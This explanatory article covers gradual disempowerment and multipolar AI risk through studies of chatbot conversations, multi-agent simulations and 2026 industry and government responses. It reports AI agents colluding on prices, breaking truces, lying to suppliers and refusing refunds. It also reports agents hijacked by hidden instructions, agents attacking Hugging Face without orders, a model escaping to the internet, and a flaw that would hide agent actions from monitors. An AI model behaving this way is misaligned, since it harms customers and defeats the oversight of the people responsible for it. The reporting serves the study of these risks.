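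A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what is at stake in Jedlička's main objection. Suppose people lose 2% of their original influence each year, plus a tenth of everything they have lost so far. They would have none left after 19 years. If resistance wins back 5% of the accumulated loss each year, they would lose all their influence after 26 years instead. If it wins back 15%, the loss levels off at 40%. Resistance therefore has to be stronger than the reinforcing feedback to stop the process, because weaker resistance only delays it.

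Jedlička's charge isn't entirely fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes and revolts at length as forms of resistance, and as the reason institutions have served people so far. They also ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it. But they focus mainly on how AI would weaken existing forms of resistance, and pay little attention to the new opposition AI might provoke while people still had the power to act.

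The history of strikes fits both views. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites had less to bargain with, and the British government sent soldiers against them. Resistance seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting, but rising wages might hide the problem at first. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. He gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much weaker reasons to think it won't happen, because he doesn't specify under what conditions resistance would win.

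### Evidence from chatbot conversations

All these accounts rest mainly on argument and historical comparison. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published related measurements. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

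They considered a person disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, a chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it than she otherwise would, or write a public comment in her name that misrepresents her opinion.

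Because a conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a chatbot confirms a delusion or a user hands over moral decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

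| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as a crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health | about 5% |
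| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that had severe potential to lead users to false beliefs. In some conversations, Claude assured users that they were the victims of elaborate conspiracies. In others, users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. The conversations probably show only some of the actual harm, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

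They also examined conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so companies that train their chatbots to win approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. Hendrycks similarly expected customers to reward systems that only appear useful.

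All of this is weak evidence about whether people are losing influence over institutions. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters can still vote, go on strike and keep a job that his employer needs done. A factory worker might lose all her bargaining power to a machine even if she never uses a chatbot and understands her situation perfectly. Sharma and colleagues' definition would not count her as disempowered, because her beliefs are true and her actions fit her values. They deliberately distinguish the disempowerment they study from the more lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

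The sample is also unsuited to that question because it covers one company's consumer product over eight days, whereas firms and ministries would hand over decisions mostly through other software. Adding up individual cases wouldn't help much either, because badly advised people might make different mistakes, which could largely cancel out in an election or a market.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual reliance on AI could affect institutions. Before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working without it. If those who use AI are more productive but their work reflects their own values less, competition could spread that work through the economy. To test this, researchers would have to compare the decisions of people using AI with those of people working without it, and check which group gained business. Evidence about the larger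 claim would have to come from institutions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

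## Experiments with many AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Multipolar failure would come from many AI systems acting on one another. Researchers can't reproduce a whole economy in a laboratory, but since 2024 they have studied how small groups of AI agents behave when each agent's results depend on the others. In these experiments, agents have shared a simulated lake, traded in a marketplace and run competing shops.

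### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a group of agents can fail by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | Two cars swerve to the same side to avoid a crash |
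| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none | Fishing fleets empty a lake they all depend on |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Shops agree on a minimum price |

The hundred firms that drop human review are in conflict in this sense, even though none of them wishes the others harm.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two copies failed to clear a path 31 times. Copies without this training failed twice.

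Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they result from the agents' incentives, and a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at others' expense. Aligning every agent with its owner would therefore not be enough if the owners' interests diverge, which Critch had also argued.

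Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that make failures among AI agents more likely, of which four matter most for an economy. Competition can select for aggressive or deceptive agents. Agents may be unable to make credible promises. Systems that react to one another can produce runaway feedback, as in the Flash Crash. When many agents run on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all. The other three factors are private information, abilities or goals that appear only in groups, and new openings for attackers. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare in 2025 and that their paper barely covers the benefits, such as agents that help people reach and monitor agreements.

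### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models share a resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, it collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river.

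If the lake contains *h* tons and the agents catch *x*, the stock won't be smaller next month as long as 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, so they can safely catch up to half the fish. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons in a year. If each tries to take 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 to 40 tons, and the agents empty the lake in the third month after catching only 32 tons each.

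Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each version five times. The table shows their main results, which leave out Meta's Llama 2 models.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average months survived | Average total per agent, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
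| Eight weaker models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Many of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month, so each agent got 20 tons when it could have had 120. Even an entirely selfish group would have gained more by looking after the lake. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Agents that could talk to one another overused the resource 21% less, and most of their talk was negotiation.

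The resource also lasted longer when the instructions described what would happen if everyone took too much. But according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), these instructions included the largest amount the group could safely take. The agents may have improved partly because they no longer had to calculate that amount.

These results are dated, since all the models are more than two years old. Failures in simple arithmetic should become rarer as models improve, and the stronger models of 2024 already did better than the weaker ones. A second experiment is more relevant to competition between firms. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent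 fell from 66 tons to 35.

In some runs, the four original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The group was small, everyone met each month and every catch was public, which are advantages that firms in a real market often lack. A bank, for example, can see its rivals' interest rates but usually not how carefully they review their loans.

GovSim also provides little evidence about rivals that use different AI models, because all five agents ran on the same one. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with newer models such as GPT-4.1, but still uses only one model per team to keep differences in ability from affecting the results.

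Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that compared models under the same selection pressure. Groups of Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini agents played a game in which cooperation benefits everyone but each agent is tempted to hold back. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful agents. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

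This counts against the idea that such a process leads to the same result whichever agents take part. But each population consisted of a single model, so the cooperative agents never competed with less cooperative ones. If Claude agents had lost resources to Gemini agents in a mixed population, later generations might have copied the Gemini agents.

### A marketplace run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, describes a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for an order, while each business's agent answers questions and makes offers. The larger markets had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

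A customer wants certain dishes and features, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacks even one of them is worth nothing, and one that has them all is worth twice the average price of the dishes. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid. If the dishes cost $20 on average, the customer gains $22 from a suitable meal priced at $18 and $15 from one priced at $25, but loses $10 on a $10 meal without the outdoor seating.

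When the search tool showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With a keyword search, customers gained less, but the commercial models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes. So agents could help people by asking questions that a busy customer wouldn't bother to ask.

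When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o agents, 44% with GPT-5 agents and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 agents, although the researchers had limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

Some businesses tried to mislead the customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

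The most important finding for multipolar failure is that agents strongly preferred the first offer they received, which favored whoever responded fastest. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases, and they rarely accepted the third. The preference was weakest in the contractor market with GPT-4.1, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent accepts the first, but an agent that doesn't wait will miss a better offer that arrives later.

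This preference could cause businesses that use human review to lose sales. A contractor who has an employee check every quote will often answer after rivals that let software send quotes immediately. At GPT-4.1's rates, a contractor whose quote always arrived third would make less than a quarter of the sales of one whose quote always arrived first. This could happen even if customers did not want less review or know that it was taking place. A marketplace might remove this pressure by collecting offers for a few minutes and delivering them all together.

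However, the experiment does not show that businesses give in to this pressure. Bansal and colleagues studied markets in which agents did not learn from earlier sales, so no business could discover that speed wins customers and then dismiss its reviewers. They suggest studying markets that change over time and recommend that people keep control of the most important purchases.

### Shops with rivals

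AI agents have also run real shops. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines, run by six models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Because this figure is sales rather than profit, it doesn't show whether the agents could have stayed in business without support.

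Simulations let researchers repeat the same year many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), every model, including the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had some runs that ended in failure. An agent might treat an order as delivered before it had arrived, then get stuck on irrelevant tasks or give up.

A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, averaged $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechFeed. AI agents can now run a simple simulated business for a year without human help, at least when the simulation supplies customers, goods and electricity.

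The survey of earlier work in *AutoVend* (2026) shows that most business simulations test one firm at a time. Vending-Bench Arena is an exception. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the round of 24 July 2026, the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models. The balances below come from TechFeed, and the other figures come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

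| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance | about $7,400 | about $7,000 | about $3,200 |
| Truces broken in six runs | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Refunds paid in six runs | $655 | $8.54 | not reported |

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one broken agreement. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If 300 customers had been split equally between the three machines and then all switched to Sol's, its profit would have risen from $65 to $192.

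This episode includes both collusion and conflict. The agents colluded against customers by agreeing to keep prices high, then broke the agreement, which lowered the price by only a cent. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, language models kept prices high without exchanging any messages, whereas these agents could negotiate but still broke their agreements. Agents that break promises this readily might be bad at fixing prices, but they might also be bad at keeping an agreement to preserve human review.

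Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices and deals to divide products between the machines. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two results come from different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but they support Hammond and colleagues' complaint that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to deal with one another.

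### Did bad behaviour pay?

Competition can wear down safeguards only if firms that drop them win often enough for others to follow. The Arena results are mixed. Opus 5 paid almost no refunds and broke the most truces, but it came second. Sol's refunds cost it about $109 a run, less than 2% of its final balance, so paying them put it at little disadvantage.

According to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in an earlier round with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes Altman, who had an obvious interest in the comparison because OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

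Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. Its better behaviour may have reduced its earnings, but it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test, so it may simply have been less capable at some tasks.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, did not continue the improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In another case, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs.

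As in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, agents in the same market behaved quite differently depending on the model. Developers therefore have some influence over how agents compete. That influence may not last, because a developer whose well-behaved agents earned less might lose customers to one whose agents earned more. A few runs with two or three rivals also don't establish which kind of agent would win in the long term. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models also play the suppliers in these simulations, so results can vary by chance between runs.

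### Copies that make the same mistake

The agents in these shops ran on different models, but many firms in a real economy would use the same one. Sharing a model makes errors harder to catch, because a second agent may miss the same ones as the first.

Suppose a bank has three AI agents check each loan, and each agent misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one bad loan in a thousand. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three miss one in ten, and the second and third checks catch nothing the first missed. In an intermediate case, all three share a blind spot covering 5% of bad loans, and their other mistakes are independent. All three then miss slightly more than 5% of bad loans, about fifty times as many as with fully independent mistakes. Adding a hundred more agents with the same blind spot would not bring the figure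 below 5%.

The bank may not notice the problem. *Scaling Sameness*, from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that when all the agents fail together, they agree and none raises an alarm, just as they would if the checks had worked. It therefore advises treating unanimous agreement on an unusual case as a possible warning.

Using models from different companies helps avoid shared errors less than one might expect. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which firms are most likely to use for important decisions. Companies often train their models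 on overlapping data, which may be part of the reason.

This figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong about the same question, and benchmark questions may differ from business decisions. It still gives firms a reason to combine AI reviewers with other methods. Gradient Institute recommends human review, fixed rules and models with substantially different training. Human review is useful because people are likely to make different mistakes from the models, but a firm that trusts its agents when they agree may see no reason to pay for it.

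Similarity between agents also has advantages. The two copies of GPT-3.5 rarely got in the ambulance's way until Hammond and colleagues trained them differently. Similar agents may predict one another more easily, which could help them cooperate but also collude. Requiring firms to use different models might make the models' mistakes more independent, but it might also lead to more misunderstandings between the firms' agents.

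Errors can also build up when each agent works on another's output. In another experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the researchers used questions to test how many of the original facts survived. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result illustrates how a system can become unreliable even if the loss at each step looks acceptable.

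### Agents that acted together without orders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately began to work together without being told to. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI contained the agents and then paused some of its training. The incident is strong evidence that large groups of agents can act together without orders, but it is not evidence about market competition, because a single developer ran and contained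 all the agents.

### Competition in which oversight costs money

None of the experiments described here tests the central claim of the argument for multipolar failure, that firms under long-term competition will give up costly oversight. The agents in GovSim had no oversight to give up. The businesses in the Magentic Marketplace could not learn from their sales, and the shops in the Arena had no human reviewers. The racing game by Fernández Domingos and Han offered a choice between safe and unsafe development, but the players were people, and each pair played only a short game.

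A closer test would let many AI-run firms compete for decades of simulated time. Each firm could pay for reviewers who catch errors but slow down its decisions, and some of the damage from errors would fall on other firms. Profitable firms would expand, and new firms that copied them would replace the bankrupt ones. Researchers could measure how much review survived. They could also swap in different AI models to see whether the outcome depends on the agents. Or they could temporarily pay all the firms to bring back review, and see whether it disappears again when the payments stop.

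The length of the test matters because a small advantage can take decades to show, as with the automated companies that grew only slightly faster than the rest. If firms with human review start with 95% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while firms without it grow by 8%, the firms with review still have 94.9% of the market after one year. A one-year simulation like the Arena would probably miss this trend.

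The growth rates would have to come from real firms, because in a simulation researchers could produce almost any result by choosing how much review costs and how much damage errors do. Testing whether people could regain control would be even harder, because researchers can end a simulation whenever they like and nobody depends on a simulated shop for food.

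## Competition and restraint in 2025 and 2026

There is now some evidence on two questions that simulated shops cannot answer: how quickly real firms are handing decisions to AI, and whether a company with real rivals would accept a disadvantage for the sake of caution. Surveys track how firms use AI, and in 2026 AI companies repeatedly had to choose between speed and safety.

### How much firms have handed over

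The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. These figures measure only whether a firm uses AI, so a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a lender whose software approves loans by itself.

Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents act as well as advise, so this figure is a closer measure of delegation. It still does not show how much human approval firms have removed, because a firm can run thousands of agents and have an employee approve every contract they draft.

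McKinsey also found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37%. This matters for the first link of the argument, that competition rewards less oversight. In Critch's story, automated companies take business from the others. If most firms report no effect of AI on their profits, automated rivals are probably not yet driving many of them out of business. Managers may still copy one another in the hope of profits later, so adoption can spread well before competition forces it.

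AI companies have delegated more work to AI than most companies have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how much of the work engineers planned or how carefully they reviewed the code before accepting it.

Anthropic later came closer to measuring decisions when it published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security (2026). A count of interventions is more informative than a count of lines of code, but it could fall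 either because agents need less help or because people have stopped checking.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, gives AI agents two ways to pay for purchases. A customer can approve each basket before the agent pays, or can sign an instruction in advance, such as a price limit for concert tickets, and let the agent buy when it finds a match. The second method leaves the decision to buy to the agent, within limits the customer sets. The signed instructions leave a record, unlike the payments in the Production Web, which auditors could not follow. The protocol shows that companies are preparing for purchases without a person present, but not how many such purchases take place.

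None of these figures measures how many decisions go unchecked, so they don't show whether firms that use AI heavily review its work carefully or only as a formality.

### A pledge that depends on rivals

The AI industry is a useful place to study the effects of competitive pressure because its companies publish rules for their own conduct, so outsiders can see what companies do with a rule when following it puts them at a disadvantage.

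Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

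This is good evidence for the first link, since a company known for caring about safety loosened a promise because of what its rivals might do. In the 2013 race model, a leader that knew its rivals were close behind likewise took few precautions.

If every developer adopted the condition, at most one would ever have to pause, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. No developer would have to pause in a close race, when pauses would be most useful.

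Anthropic's position is defensible, because if only the most careful company stops, the others keep going and the least careful ones set the pace. The last careful firm among the hundred that dropped human review was in the same situation, and it too was better off following the rest. Anthropic's new policy also replaced the promise to stop with promises to issue regular risk reports and publish a plan for safety work. A change in a written policy does not establish how a company will behave in an emergency, as events that summer showed.

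### Pauses that lasted days or weeks

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

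In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026).

These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down. OpenAI gave up training time and held back a product even though it was competing with its rivals for the same customers. The pauses also show that, for now, the fourth link does not hold for the companies' own training, since the training stopped when people decided to stop it.

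The September pause, however, lasted at most eleven days. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its defences and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own defences and blocked internet access before restarting training.

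Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI stopped for as long as the repairs required or for as long as it thought competition allowed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

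That vulnerability is relevant to the second link, opacity. A company can employ people who monitor its agents well, yet some of what the agents do is never shown to them. OpenAI learned about this gap because it let outsiders look for one. A firm that only buys AI agents may lack both the access and the expertise to do the same.

The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses are also limited evidence of restraint, because they followed break-ins or attempts to get past security controls, and everyone could identify the company responsible. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the example of the hundred firms, each firm bore only a hundredth of the damage it caused. A company that has to notify its victims and answer to investigators bears much more, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when the damage consists of slightly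 worse decisions spread across a whole economy, because nobody sends such notices.

A temporary stop also reduces a firm's output less than permanent oversight does. A firm that closes for two weeks loses about 4% of a year's output, once. If careful review holds a firm's growth to 5% a year while its rivals grow by 8%, the firm will shrink to half its original size relative to them in about 25 years. The companies accepted a temporary loss in 2026, but it is unknown whether they would accept a permanent reduction in growth.

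### Leaders who wanted everyone to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow its pace and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A letter from employees had almost the same title, "Pacing the Frontier". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

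The essay is consistent with the policy that Anthropic had adopted seven months earlier, because a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down.

In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said publicly that they favoured a slower pace. Their statements also help answer a question from the 2021 dispute, which was why boards would fail to arrange a deal when each wanted the others to stop. The statements rule out two possible explanations, that the companies had not noticed the problem and that they had not told one another about it.

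The second of Amodei's steps, an agreement on pace, is the hard one. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time, but it can train its next model as quickly as before. Under an agreement on pace, it would lose customers if a rival cheated, and competition authorities might object to rivals deciding together how fast to improve their products. It is not surprising, then, that the companies began with evaluators. Their promises on evaluators are valuable because outsiders would need that kind of access to check any later agreement on pace, but they are weak evidence that such an agreement is coming.

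### The White House accord

The US government took up the idea of checks but not of a slower pace. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Companies monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it independently, and a board committee reviews the company's compliance.

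The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

The first deadlines came more than two months after the signing. On 3 December, officials met the companies, and the White House announced the dates below, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

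| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim) |

None of these dates had passed when the officials and companies met, so it was too early to tell whether the signers would keep their promises. The common timetable weakens one reason for dropping safeguards, because a company that pays for an auditor in the same month as its rivals does not fall behind them by doing so. But the accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for leaving, and each company can still gain by doing less than it promised if nobody notices.

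Whether anyone notices depends on auditors hired by the companies themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but her question is a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless. Auditors competing for six wealthy clients could face similar pressure to lower their standards.

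Even strict audits would not address most of the argument for multipolar failure, because the accord's controls apply to each company's own models. The two freight companies' agents obey their owners, but as they bid against each other they eliminate the time for checking loads. Each agent could still pass every control when examined separately. The accord is better suited to active loss of control.

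### Washington and Beijing

In 2021 Shulman predicted that the major powers would step in before competition became fatal. In September 2026, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

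Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding like the ones in Critch's *Flash War*. Suppose AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station without orders. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would at least give them a way to start talking. The investor Stephen Wu points out in the same article that its usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and on who answers. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would each require different people to answer.

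Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

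The most specific result concerned weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi also asked that AI remain "under human control".

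The agreement addresses the danger of fully automatic retaliation, but much depends on what the person does. The human teams in *Flash War* made no difference because they had instructions to retaliate. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a recommendation she cannot check does not control the decision. The agreement will protect people only if armed forces give that officer time, information and permission to refuse.

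Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the agreement on military use would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because Trump was confident the United States was ahead.

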